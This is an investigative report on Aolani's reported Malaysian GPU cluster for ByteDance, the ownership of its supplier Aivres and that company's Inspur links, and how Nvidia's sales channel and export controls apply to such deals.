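Nscale also shows how heavily a young neocloud can depend on one tenant. Aolani has not published what share of its revenue comes from ByteDance. Tom's Hardware thought it highly likely that leasing to ByteDance was Aolani's main business, but it was guessing from the H100 lease. Dependence on one tenant can be temporary. According to Morales, the Norwegian deal helped Nscale win contracts worth billions of dollars with Anthropic and Microsoft.

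The comparison is limited by scale. At the average price per chip in the Malaysian plan, 2,000 B200s would cost about $140 million, not far above what Aolani already had. Nscale's later business is closer in size. The Financial Times reported that Nscale has about $3 billion of leasing deals with Chinese companies, including ByteDance and Tencent, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). Under one of them, Tencent will use 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia. These deals make a multi-billion-dollar contract between ByteDance and a neocloud more plausible, but they are not evidence that Aolani raised the money for one.

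### What Aolani has announced since March 2026

Aolani said very little about its customers in March. It has since issued a series of announcements, mostly through the same public-relations agency, that describe a company with many kinds of customers but never mention ByteDance.

The first was July's software project with Rafay Systems on GB200 racks. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Aolani & Rafay deploy NVIDIA DSX OS on GB200 NVL72* that users can create their own virtual machines, workspaces and services on the platform without waiting for Aolani's staff. This is most useful when many customers share the hardware. A company that rented all 500 racks would probably run its own software, so these may not be the racks meant for ByteDance. They could also be a small part of the cluster that Aolani was using to test the software.

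In August, Aolani began selling access to AI models by the token to customers who do not want to manage chips. In September, Aolani (2026) named a customer, FriendliAI, a San Francisco company that runs AI models for other businesses. This supports Aolani's statement in March that it would serve several companies. The announcement does not give the number of chips or the value of the contract, so FriendliAI could be a large or very small customer.

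The agreement with Nvidia followed on 21 September. Aolani said that 22,000 more chips would go into one site in Malaysia and one in the Philippines in early 2027. These chips are Blackwell Ultras, the B300 generation, and would bring Aolani's total to over 48,000 chips and more than 100 megawatts. Aolani's Philippine project with YCO Cloud will also use Blackwell Ultras, with 10,000 or more due in the first quarter of 2027. If these are part of the 22,000, as the dates and chip type suggest, up to 12,000 are left for Malaysia.

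Xinhua reported that the October letters of intent for 500 megawatts would raise Aolani's planned capacity in Malaysia to as much as 580 megawatts by 2027, from about 80 megawatts committed in 2026. The 80 megawatts are a better guide to what Aolani can do, because letters of intent usually bind neither side to go ahead. Filling 500 megawatts with racks at $5 million each would also cost Aolani roughly $12 billion to $17 billion, five to seven times the cost of the ByteDance plan.

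### How much of the reported cluster exists

| Announced figure | Chips | Power | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Aolani sites | Over 48,000 | Over 100 MW | Early 2027 |
| New chips, Malaysia and the Philippines | 22,000 | Not given | Early 2027 |
| First phase in the Philippines | Over 10,000 | Not given | First quarter of 2027 |
| Commitments in Malaysia | Not given | About 80 MW | Committed in 2026 |

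Subtracting the 22,000 new chips from 48,000 leaves about 26,000, which is 10,000 fewer than in the reported cluster alone. Some of the 26,000 are presumably the older H100s. Assuming an eight-chip H100 server cost between $250,000 and $300,000, Aolani's $100 million of hardware in March could have included about 3,000 H100s. That would leave about 23,000 Blackwell chips, or 320 racks.

Aolani said that the new chips would bring its "total deployment" to over 48,000, but it did not say how many of the other chips were already running. At the reported average price, 23,000 Blackwell chips would have cost about $1.6 billion. Aolani has not announced raising that much between March and September, although as a private company it does not have to.

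One explanation is that Aolani installed or ordered only part of the cluster in the original plan. It may have run short of money, racks or building space, so that the rest was postponed or cancelled.

Another possibility is that the missing chips are among the 22,000. If all of Aolani's chips outside the Philippines are in Malaysia, it will have about 38,000 there by early 2027, enough for the reported 36,000 and a couple of thousand H100s. The power figures fit this reading well. At HPE's stated power per GB200 rack, plus Epoch AI's allowance for networking and storage, 80 megawatts would supply about 38,000 chips, and the 10,000 in the Philippines would need about 21 megawatts more. The total of 101 megawatts is consistent with Aolani's "more than 100". On this reading, up to 12,000 of the chips for ByteDance would be B300s instead of the reported B200s.

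But the figures fit only if the 80 megawatts refers to IT power. If it includes cooling and electrical losses, the same supply would run only about 27,000 to 32,000 chips, which is closer to the 26,000. Aolani did not say which it meant. Aolani (2026) has since announced a partnership with Karman, a power-management company, to get 50% more computing from the same power supply, which complicates such estimates.

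ByteDance may also have changed its plan and taken fewer chips, or none beyond its H100s, while Aolani found other customers for the racks it bought. The paused loan is evidence that ByteDance did not withdraw completely, because in November banks were still considering finance for chips that it would use in Malaysia. But the loan is too small to have paid for the whole cluster. If banks lent 70% of the price, $480 million would support the purchase of about 8,000 to 10,000 chips, depending on whether the racks were GB200s or GB300s.

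The two totals may also cover different things. Aolani could have left out hardware that it runs for a single customer. It could also have counted superchips instead of B200s, which would make the reported cluster 18,000 and fit it easily within the 26,000. These explanations need more support than the others because they depart from the natural meanings of "total deployment" and "GPUs".

The public figures don't show which of these possibilities is correct. A handful of GB200 racks would have been enough for the July project, and nobody has published a delivery record, loan document or site inspection that gives the number of racks.

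## Aivres, its owners and its record as a supplier

Aivres, the reported supplier of the 500 systems, has a much longer public record than Aolani. It has exported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers to Southeast Asia, so it could have handled an order of this size. It began as the American arm of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US government has linked to military supercomputers. On 1 December 2026 Reuters reported that Nvidia did not plan to sell to Aivres.

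### What Aivres makes and sells

Aivres Systems sells servers and storage equipment to data centres. Its company profile in *Aivres B2B Case Studies & Customer Successes* puts its headquarters and manufacturing in Silicon Valley. The case studies feature modest customers, such as a German university that bought liquid-cooled servers.

Its current products are much larger. ServeTheHome's *Aivres NVIDIA Vera Rubin at its NVIDIA GTC 2026 Booth* describes an NVL72 rack for the newer Vera Rubin chips, which Aivres showed at Nvidia's conference that year. ServeTheHome also saw a liquid-cooled rack of B300 servers there. Aivres therefore had the designs for the kind of rack in the Malaysian plan. The trade records are more useful than the booth as evidence of volume.

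### From Inspur Systems to Aivres

Inspur Group is one of China's largest server makers. BIS put it on the Entity List on 2 March 2023. The listing named the group, and industry insiders said at the time that chip companies were trying to work out whether they also had to stop supplying its many subsidiaries, according to Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*.

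The American subsidiary was then called Inspur Systems. It belonged to Inspur Electronic Information Industry ("Inspur Electronic" below), the group's server company, whose shares trade in Shenzhen. Asia Times traced the name change through Inspur Electronic's filings. In August 2023, five months after the US listing, the company's interim report called its wholly owned American distribution unit Aivres Systems Inc.

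The business seems to have changed little. The New York Times found that the sign on the Silicon Valley office switched from Inspur to Aivres soon after the listing, and that the same staff kept working in the same offices, according to IANS's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026). An undated certificate from the software company SUSE lists Aivres in Milpitas, California, as the contact for a server but refers readers to Inspur's website for the product description.

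In December 2023 the House Foreign Affairs Committee urged BIS to trace who owned the companies under sanctioned firms. Inspur Electronic's annual report for 2023, published the following April, no longer included Aivres or the American operations. Inspur Electronic may have sold Aivres, moved it elsewhere in the group or stopped mentioning it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted against Inspur again in March 2025. Its *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added six subsidiaries for helping Inspur develop supercomputers for military use, particularly by acquiring or trying to acquire American technology. Five were in mainland China and Hong Kong, and one was in Taiwan. They included Inspur Electronic, which was listed with eight aliases, including IEIT Systems. Aivres was not listed, either as a subsidiary or as an alias.

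BIS did not explain the omission. One possible reason is that the law behind the Entity List authorises a list of "foreign persons", and Aivres is an American company. Its absence is therefore poor evidence that BIS had examined the company and found nothing wrong.

A Taiwanese company with the Aivres name may already be on the Entity List under an older name. BIS's entry for Inspur Taiwan gives "Digital Cloud Ltd." as an alias and an address in Banqiao, a district of New Taipei City. A reader's comment under a ServeTheHome review of an Aivres server, citing Chinese Wikipedia, claims that an Inspur subsidiary called Digital Cloud, in the same district, took the name Aivres in August 2024. The comment is weak evidence, and the two companies may not be the same. A compliance officer should find out whether any Taiwanese company helped build, sell or service the racks, and check its registration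 number as well as its name.

### Five versions of the ownership

Published accounts disagree about who owns Aivres now. In the table, each arrow runs from an owner to the company it owns.

| Source of the version | Chain of ownership | Inspur Group's share of Aivres |
|---|---|---|
| WireScreen, March 2025 | Inspur Group → (one third) Inspur Electronic → (100%) Aivres | 33%, indirectly |
| PC Gamer, from the Wall Street Journal | Inspur → (one third) unnamed parent → (share not given) Aivres | At most 33% by this route |
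| Asia Times, from the Wall Street Journal | Inspur → (33%) Aivres; owners of the other 67% not named | 33% |
| A columnist on Eastmoney.com | Common owner → Inspur Electronic, and common owner → Aivres; shares not given | Unknown |
| Unnamed Chinese commentators | China Greatwall → (full control) Aivres | Presumably none |

The first three accounts probably describe the same chain of ownership. WireScreen, a company that compiles corporate records, reported that Inspur Electronic owned all of Aivres and that Inspur Group owned a third of Inspur Electronic, which would give Inspur Group an indirect stake of about 33% in Aivres. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* mentions the intermediate company without naming it, while Asia Times omits it and reports that Inspur has a 33% stake in Aivres itself.

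Leaving it out changes who appears to own Aivres. In WireScreen's version, a single company on the Entity List owns all of Aivres. In Asia Times's version, two thirds belongs to unnamed owners, who might be American employees or a Chinese state fund. Asia Times compares the 33% with a 50% ownership test, but it may be testing the wrong stake in the ownership chain. What that test means for an American company is a separate legal question.

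Inspur Group may control Inspur Electronic even though it owns only a third of the shares. In a company with many small shareholders, a third is often enough to choose the board, and BIS calls Inspur Electronic a subsidiary of the group.

The Eastmoney columnist, whom Asia Times quotes, says that Aivres was once a unit of Inspur Electronic but is now its "sister company". This would explain why Aivres disappeared from the annual report. The columnist gives no date, buyer or percentage for the change in ownership, and was arguing that sanctions on Aivres would not hurt Inspur Electronic's shareholders. Inspur Electronic's shares fell 3.8% on the first trading day after the New York Times published its investigation, so shareholders may have been less sure of this.

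The claim about China Greatwall Technology Group, which belongs to China's central government, has the least support. Asia Times notes that the commentators who make it cite no official announcement. Even if the claim were true, Aivres would only have passed from one Chinese owner to another.

Inspur Electronic owned all of Aivres in the middle of 2023. This is the best-supported fact about Aivres's ownership, because Inspur Electronic published it. WireScreen's later entry could reflect current ownership or an outdated filing. To find out which, an investigator would start with the notes to Inspur Electronic's accounts, because a Chinese listed company has to include the subsidiaries it controls, and Aivres's sales are too large to overlook. If Inspur Electronic sold Aivres, there should be a contract with a date, a price and a buyer. China Greatwall's accounts would show whether it had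 become the owner.

Aivres could settle the dispute over its ownership by producing its share register. It may also hold copies of Form 5472, which an American company at least 25% foreign-owned must file with the tax authorities when it does business with related companies. The form identifies the company's large foreign shareholders. It is confidential, but a lender can ask for it as a condition of the loan. California's company filings are public and easier to get, but they list directors and officers and usually not shareholders. Court papers might also help. The same commenter on ServeTheHome says that a lawsuit by Hewlett Packard Enterprise against Inspur Group, number 5:24-cv-02220 in the federal court for Northern California, contains the claim that Inspur owns Aivres. Even if it does, a plaintiff's allegation is weaker evidence than an ownership document that the defendants had to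 hand over.

### What Aivres shipped to Southeast Asia

The New York Times published the largest study of Aivres's business, *How a Blacklisted Chinese Tech Giant Kept Buying America's Best A.I. Chips*, in September 2026. Its reporters reviewed thousands of shipping records, corporate documents and supply contracts. They also travelled to California, China and Southeast Asia and interviewed over a dozen people, including current and former officials, technology executives and analysts, according to Eastern Mirror.

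The reporters found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology from the United States to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, an average of about $240 million a month. Computers with Blackwell chips and similar equipment made up more than $3 billion of the total. At $2.5 billion, the Malaysian plan would have come close to the value of all the Blackwell machines the reporters counted in that period, which would have made it a very large order for Aivres but not an implausible one.

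An earlier investigation, The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), reproduced one of the shipping records. It covers servers with Nvidia H800 chips, with a declared value of $25.4 million, that Aivres sent by air from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur on 27 June 2024. The importer was Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of the neocloud Megaspeed. The record includes the server's model number and both companies' addresses, but not the final customer or where the servers went after customs. A reporter who visited Speedmatrix's registered address found a run-down shopfront with a construction company's sign.

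Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology, worth nearly $2 billion, in the year to June 2025, and Aivres supplied most of the chips. Internal Megaspeed documents that Reuters reviewed in late 2026 record the orders behind such shipments. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest orders that Speedmatrix placed with Aivres. The last column shows each order's value divided by its number of units.

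| Order | Value | Units | Per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 "computing modules", July 2025 | $804 million | 249 | $3.2 million |
| Extra components for those modules | $136 million | – | $0.5 million |
| H100 servers | $578 million | 2,362 | $245,000 |
| H200 servers | $547 million | 2,248 | $243,000 |
| H100 servers, a further order | $265 million | 1,088 | $244,000 |
| H200 servers, a further order | About $199 million | 818 | $243,000 |

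The orders total about $2.5 billion, which is coincidentally also the reported price of Aolani's hardware. So Aivres had already agreed to supply a young neocloud in Malaysia on this scale.

Aivres may not have delivered everything Megaspeed ordered. The H100 and H200 orders come to $1.6 billion, which fits the nearly $2 billion of shipments in the trade records. But those records indicate that Megaspeed had stopped receiving advanced Nvidia chips by late July 2025, the month of the GB300 order. Reuters could not establish which orders Aivres fulfilled, who used the equipment or whether anyone obtained the export licences that might have been needed.

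The GB300 "modules" in the documents are almost certainly whole racks, since they cost $3.2 million each. With the extra components they cost $3.8 million, well below the $5 million a rack in Aolani's Malaysian plan. Prices may have risen between July 2025 and March 2026, but a lender would still want an itemised quote from Aivres.

The fullest retelling of the September investigation, *美國禁令爆大漏洞！中企「換招牌、繞道」拿到輝達AI晶片* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, reports that the equipment went to data centres and technology companies in Southeast Asia, some of which provide cloud computing to Alibaba and ByteDance. Megaspeed's documents support this. They list a $445 million agreement with Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, for 2,248 computing modules. One of the orders from Aivres was for exactly that number of H200 servers, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Aivres probably built those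 servers, Speedmatrix bought them and Alibaba rented them.

The New York Times also reported, citing four anonymous officials, that federal officials had begun to look into Aivres's business. It was not clear how far the inquiry had got.

### Whether the servers went on to China

Secondhand reports of the September investigation disagree on whether the servers went to China. IANS, an Indian news agency, wrote that the exports went first to Southeast Asia, "from where they were diverted to China", which would be smuggling on an enormous scale. Eastern Mirror printed the same text, so the two outlets count as one source. Asia Times and 自由時報 instead reported that Chinese customers used the servers remotely, in data centres in Southeast Asia, which is the kind of access Aolani was reportedly going to sell.

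The second version is much better supported. It identifies the data centres' Chinese customers and matches Megaspeed's documents, which record agreements for computing capacity. Reuters noted that those documents do not show any hardware reaching China, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The New York Times may have encouraged the confusion with its summary line, reproduced by the aggregator AInauten, that Inspur's subsidiary kept shipping chips "to feed China's leading A.I. firms". A hurried reader could take this to mean shipping them to China.

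Part of the investigation concerns servers that entered China. Maginfra, a Chinese company, imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia in six months, and over 1,500 of them were priced in the range of advanced AI machines. Maginfra has state backing and an address near Inspur's headquarters, and several inventors on its patents are former Inspur employees. Chinese universities, including some that do defence research, had sought or obtained Maginfra and Inspur servers with advanced chips.

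自由時報 presents this as another supply chain and does not trace Maginfra's servers to Aivres. Even if Aivres had supplied all of them, $700 million is an eighth of the $5.6 billion, so it could not justify the claim that all the exports went to China. Diversion on that scale should still worry anyone who buys from Aivres or lends against its racks. The serial numbers of Maginfra's servers would show who built them.

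The diversion that researchers have documented is far smaller than either figure. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It considers this total almost certainly too low. It counted only chips that available documents explicitly named, so it would have missed any servers that Maginfra's suppliers described vaguely on customs forms.

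Megaspeed, Aivres's large customer, is under more direct suspicion. An American export-control official visited its Malaysian data centre in September 2024, and people familiar with the visit said some of the Nvidia equipment was still in boxes. Officials suspected that some chips had gone to China but had no conclusive evidence. Nvidia said in October 2025 that its staff had visited several times and found no diversion. On 23 November 2026 the American government blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex over possible diversion. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex.

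Speedmatrix is now on the blacklist too, and its landlord DayOne has cut ties with it, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). Aolani is a different customer, so none of this is evidence against it. But this does mean that a lender can learn very little about a company from Aivres's decision to sell to it.

### The Indonesian deal with INF Tech

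In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal described a smaller deal that had almost the same form as the Malaysian plan. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, Aivres bought Blackwell chips from Nvidia and built them into GB200 racks. It then found a customer for the computing power, INF Tech, a Shanghai company that develops AI for finance and health. Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, bought 32 racks from Aivres for about $100 million, but only after INF Tech had signed a contract with it. The racks were in Indosat's data centre in Jakarta by October 2025.

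| | Indonesia | Malaysia, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Server maker | Aivres | Aivres |
| Owner of the racks | Indosat | Aolani |
| Chinese customer | INF Tech | ByteDance |
| Racks | 32 | About 500 |
| Blackwell chips | 2,304 | About 36,000 |
| Hardware cost | About $100 million | Over $2.5 billion |
| Cost per rack | $3.1 million | $5 million |

In Indonesia, Aivres knew who would use the racks before it sold them, because it had introduced the two sides. A server maker that makes such an introduction can't later say that the end user was only its customer's concern. Nobody has reported that Aivres introduced ByteDance to Aolani, and it may not have needed to, because Aolani was already leasing H100 servers to ByteDance. A lender should still ask who brought the parties together and whether anyone earned a commission.

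INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, is an American citizen born in China who also heads the AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. Tom's Hardware reports that representatives of the university took part in the negotiations, while PC Gamer describes them as Qi's representatives. If Fudan took part, its researchers may also have expected to use the racks, although only INF Tech signed. INF Tech told the Journal that it does no research with military applications and complies with American export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said that American and Chinese customers go through the same checks and that Indosat supports any customer who passes them.

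Export-control lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement was legal. PC Gamer repeats this but also writes that the racks were "delivered to Chinese shores". Both cannot be true, because American rules barred Blackwell chips from China. Delivery to Jakarta also makes more commercial sense, because Indosat bought the racks to rent them out from its own site. Asia Times seems to have made a similar mistake. It says the Journal reported in November 2025 that Aivres servers had been diverted into China, but according to Tom's Hardware, the Journal's story that month was about racks that stayed in Indonesia.

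Indosat, which is not a hyperscaler, paid Aivres $3.1 million a rack. Patel and Nishball estimate that a hyperscaler would pay the same for a GB200 rack alone. This somewhat weakens the idea that Aolani's racks cost more because Aolani is a small buyer.

### What Aivres and Nvidia have said

Aivres did not respond to the Journal about the Indonesian deal, to the New York Times for either of its investigations, or to Reuters in December 2026. Inspur did not respond to the New York Times or Reuters either. The public record on these deals therefore lacks Aivres's own account, including of who owns it.

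Nvidia long defended its partners. After the Indonesian story and again in March 2026, it said that its compliance staff clear partners before delivery. In May 2026 it named Aivres, which had held its "elite" partner status, among more than 20 companies starting full production of servers for its next generation of chips. In September its spokesman John Rizzo told the New York Times that Nvidia does not support diversion, sells to well-known partners and works with them to make sure sales follow the export rules.

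By 1 December Nvidia's position had changed. A spokesperson told Reuters that Nvidia was finishing its checks on Aivres and had no plans to sell it anything. The spokesperson did not give a reason or say when sales had stopped. The timing is odd, because a company usually finishes its checks before deciding whether to sell, and Nvidia had been supplying Aivres for years.

The effect on Aolani depends on how many racks Aivres had already delivered. Aolani would keep those despite Nvidia's decision, but it would need to know who will repair them and supply spare parts. Any racks still on order would have to be built with chips Aivres already holds or bought from another server maker, at a new price and delivery date. A bank financing such racks should ask for proof that they exist before it releases any money.

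The US government has not publicly accused Aivres of wrongdoing, and Aivres was not on the Entity List in early December 2026. Its former parent was on the list, as were two of the companies that bought or rented its servers.

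## How Nvidia's sales channel supplies cloud providers

Nvidia's decision not to sell to Aivres affects Aolani because a neocloud often has no purchase contract with Nvidia and instead buys from a server maker, which buys from Nvidia. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note in its annual report for the year to 25 January 2026, calls companies that buy from Nvidia "direct customers" and companies that buy through them "indirect customers". Server makers and distributors are direct customers, and neoclouds are indirect ones.

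### From order to installation

Aolani and Aivres have not published a contract for the Malaysian racks, but an order of this kind would normally go through six steps.

1. Aolani agrees the specification, price and delivery dates with Aivres and pays a deposit.
2. Aivres orders parts from Nvidia, which confirms how many it will supply and when. Nvidia says its own staff clear the cloud company before any products reach it.
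3. Contract manufacturers make the parts. TSMC produces the chips in Taiwan, and companies such as Foxconn and Wistron mount them on circuit boards.
4. Nvidia delivers the parts to Aivres and invoices it.
5. Aivres builds and tests the racks, exports them to Malaysia and invoices Aolani.
6. Technicians connect the racks to the landlord's power and cooling. Aolani tests the cluster, pays Aivres the balance and starts to bill ByteDance.

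Smaller server makers can buy Nvidia products through a distributor, which adds a step to this chain. An original design manufacturer, such as Quanta of Taiwan, can shorten the chain by building unbranded machines directly for a large cloud company. In the Indonesian deal with INF Tech, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres in California, according to Tom's Hardware. Aivres therefore probably bought directly from Nvidia for its other customers too.

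Aivres had supplied Aolani before the Malaysian plan became public. The evidence comes through CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026), an investigation of Nvidia customers with Chinese owners. ChinaTechNews.com's summary of it, *based firms with Chinese owners buying advanced Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026), adds that a New York Times study of trade records found Aivres servers going to Megaspeed and Aolani. The summary does not give Aolani's share, and the servers may have been the H100s that Aolani was already leasing to ByteDance.

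The timing of payments can strain a server maker's finances. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) records $40.7 billion of unpaid customer bills at the end of April 2026, against $81.6 billion of revenue in the quarter, so its customers take about 45 days to pay on average. Aivres might have to pay for the parts before Aolani accepted the racks. The reported $2.5 billion is more than ten months of Aivres's average exports to Southeast Asia, so Aivres would have good reason to ask for a large deposit or deliver in stages.

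Ownership of the racks passes from Nvidia to Aivres and then from Aivres to Aolani. The contract normally specifies when this happens. If it does not, and California law applies, Aolani becomes the owner when Aivres hands the racks to the freight company, unless Aivres has agreed to deliver them at the destination. Aolani could therefore own the racks while they are still in California, or only once they reach Malaysia. A lender needs to know which, because a claim on Aolani's assets is worth little while Aivres still owns the racks.

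The delivery terms also affect who handles the export. If the buyer collects the racks at the factory, its own freight agent may prepare the export declaration, and the server maker has less control over where the racks go.

### How Nvidia divides up scarce chips

Nvidia does not publish a formula for allocating chips when demand exceeds supply. Two direct customers accounted for 22% and 14% of its revenue in the year to January 2026, or about $48 billion and $30 billion. Aivres's exports to Southeast Asia, at roughly $2.9 billion a year, equal a little over 1% of Nvidia's revenue. A cloud company that orders through a small server maker depends both on its own standing with Nvidia and on how many chips that maker can get.

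Nvidia can also attach conditions to supply. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Financial Times story, based on five unnamed people, that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. Sales staff communicated the rule orally, and it covers only new contracts. InternetUA's *Nvidia зобов'язала дата-центри продавати щонайменше 51% послуг не китайським клієнтам* (2026) adds that the rule applies worldwide and that Nvidia's sales and regional teams monitor compliance. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the rule.

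Aolani would struggle to meet this limit if it carried out the plan in full. The 36,000 chips reportedly meant for ByteDance would be 75% of the 48,000 that Aolani expects to have by early 2027. A contract that ByteDance signed before the rule would be exempt, but a new one might not be. The rule isn't written down, and accounts differ on whether Nvidia measures services sold or chips rented.

By late November, some companies selling Nvidia chips would not supply a neocloud that meant to rent any of the capacity from those chips to Chinese firms, two unnamed sources told CNBC, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Aolani could still buy from such a seller for a customer like FriendliAI, but not for ByteDance. Nvidia also told Dell and Supermicro to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to *CBS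 Investigation* (Faisal, 2026), which does not name the countries. If Malaysia is one of them, Aolani may find it hard to replace Aivres with a larger server maker.

### Why racks in Malaysia can count as an American sale

In its annual report, Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where the customer has its headquarters, and warns that the end customer and shipping location may be elsewhere. If Nvidia sells Aivres the parts for 500 racks, the revenue counts as American even if every rack goes to Malaysia. If another supplier provided the same racks, the revenue could be assigned to a different country.

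| Company that Nvidia invoices | Headquarters | Line in Nvidia's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Aivres | California | United States |
| Gigabyte | Taiwan | Taiwan |
| Aolani, if it bought directly | Singapore | Other |

Nvidia adopted this method in the third quarter of the fiscal year and recalculated earlier years to match. For the full year it reported $149.6 billion from customers based in the United States, $42.3 billion from Taiwan, $19.7 billion from China including Hong Kong, and $4.3 billion from everywhere else. The last figure covers Europe, Japan and all of Southeast Asia, so it does not measure where the machines end up. Aivres alone sent more than $3 billion of Blackwell computers and similar equipment to Southeast Asia in under two years.

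Nvidia estimates that 76% of the data-centre revenue attributed to Taiwan came from end customers in the United States and Europe, which leaves up to $10 billion for end customers elsewhere. The note has no such estimate for American customers, so readers can't work out how much of the $149.6 billion left the country.

Sales to China are equally hard to determine from these accounts. CBS's "nearly $20 billion in sales to China" is revenue from customers headquartered there. According to Faisal, Nvidia's filings count sales to RiCloud AI, a California company with a Shenzhen parent, as American. The China figure therefore leaves out at least one Chinese-owned buyer, and it may include machines that a Chinese company installed abroad.

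Nvidia now separates "hyperscale" revenue, which includes the world's largest consumer internet companies, from revenue that includes other AI clouds. This breakdown by type of customer does not help much, because a cluster that Aolani owns and ByteDance uses could fit either category.

Nvidia states its accounting method openly, so none of this is improper. The export rules still apply, and whoever exports the racks has to declare their destination when they leave the United States. Customs records are therefore a much better source than Nvidia's accounts for finding servers in Malaysia.

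### Partner tracks and levels

The Wire China found that Nvidia's website lists almost 1,000 companies as partners, more than 120 of them in China. Nvidia groups them by what they do. Cloud partners rent out computing power, server makers build and sell machines, distributors supply other sellers, and "solution providers" mostly resell Nvidia products, often with services of their own. Requirements and benefits vary by type of partner, level and field of expertise, so Aivres's standing as a server maker is not evidence about Aolani as a cloud company.

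Some types of partner have only one level, while others have up to three, which Nvidia describes in general terms on its programme page and in *BECOME A PARTNER*.

| Level | What Nvidia expects | What the partner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | Investment in sales and technical training | Product, sales and marketing tools |
| Preferred | Progress towards training, revenue and other goals | Additional benefits |
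| Elite | The highest level of commitment | The closest relationship with Nvidia |

Because of the revenue goals, a partner's level depends partly on how much it sells. CRN's *Nvidia Expands Partner Program With New Incentives, Training* described a 1% rebate that Nvidia introduced in 2020 for elite partners in computing and visualisation. CoreWeave joined as a preferred cloud provider and later rose to become the first elite cloud provider for computing.

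How a company joins the network is less clear. Nvidia's brochure invites readers to "join now", and a spokesperson told The Wire China that companies are always free to join. But a reply in the Nvidia forum thread *How to Become an NPN Partner?* told one company that it would need an invitation and could not apply. The process may differ between tracks or have changed over time. A partner should at least be able to say who at Nvidia approved it and when.

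Nvidia publishes detailed technical standards for its cloud partners. The requirements that Nvidia (2026) updated in September apply mainly to clouds that rent capacity to Nvidia for its own service, DGX Cloud. They cover computing, storage, networking, security and telemetry, which is automatic reporting on how the machines are running. Before Nvidia will consider renting from a partner, it expects the partner to show that it can meet set service levels. These standards test how well a cloud works, so a company could meet them all and still have an owner or customer that worries an export-control official.

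Partner status brings three advantages. CBS reports that a preferred cloud partner gets priority access to advanced chips and Nvidia's software and technical support. The status also makes it easier to borrow, because a company with a good relationship with Nvidia is more likely to receive its chips and keep them running. Nvidia can also lend its name to a project, as when YCO Cloud announced its Philippine cluster as a collaboration with Aolani and Nvidia. Nvidia's credit support for Aolani is a separate agreement and goes well beyond anything in the general programme.

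Aolani is on the cloud-provider track, reportedly at a high grade. That did not prevent banks from pausing its $480 million loan in November.

Aivres is on the server-maker track, where it held elite status for computing. CBS found that Nvidia's website still listed it at that level in late November 2026, days before Nvidia told Reuters that it had no plans to sell to the company. Nvidia's spokesperson had told The Wire China that membership of the network "does not mean they receive products from us". Even the highest level does not guarantee supply, so a lender should ask for proof of a current order.

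### What Nvidia checks and what it leaves to others

Nvidia says that it sells to well-known partners, that its staff approve each of them, and that the US government designed the export rules to let companies build clouds outside controlled countries. When asked about the 51% rule, it added that America cannot win the AI race unless its AI infrastructure "wins worldwide". Nvidia's position has some merit, because it can't follow every server it helps to make and has no power to search a foreign building. If the law let a Chinese company rent the chips, Nvidia could reasonably leave changing it to the US government.

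But the defence depends on how good the clearance is, and outsiders know little about it. Nvidia did not answer CBS's questions about its background checks on RiCloud, or The Wire China's questions about its checks on partners in China. The field operations, finance and compliance teams involved presumably look at the site, ability to pay and legal risk. Outsiders can't tell whether the teams trace ownership to the ultimate parent, ask who will rent the chips, or repeat the checks when a partner orders ten times as many chips.

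Some of Nvidia's restrictions on its partners are in writing. SinoInfo, a Beijing reseller that calls itself an elite partner, published a letter from an Nvidia executive allowing it to sell data-centre products subject to "restrictions on destinations, end-users and end-use". Another Chinese partner, Shandong Yiran, told The Wire China that its agreements with Nvidia forbid sales to blacklisted companies. But The Wire China found that at least 23 of Nvidia's Chinese partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations on the Entity List for their military ties. The bids appeared in procurement records that Nvidia could have searched, though not all the tenders involved Nvidia products, and winning a bid does not prove delivery.

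Once Nvidia has sold the parts, much of the checking falls to the server maker. As the seller of the servers, it has to check the buyer, the destination and the intended use. It knows the delivery address, the freight company, who paid and who later asks for repairs. Nvidia has less of this information, especially if it sold the parts through a distributor.

US prosecutors charged several senior Supermicro employees in 2026 with smuggling about $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers into China, according to Stan's article on the 51% rule. Supermicro is one of the best-known server makers, so if the charges are true, a maker's reputation offers only limited protection against smuggling.

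*Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reported that Bloomberg had traced a GB300 rack in Shanghai to the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte. This does not establish who took the rack to China. Gigabyte may have sold it to a buyer that appeared legitimate, but its sales records should identify that buyer.

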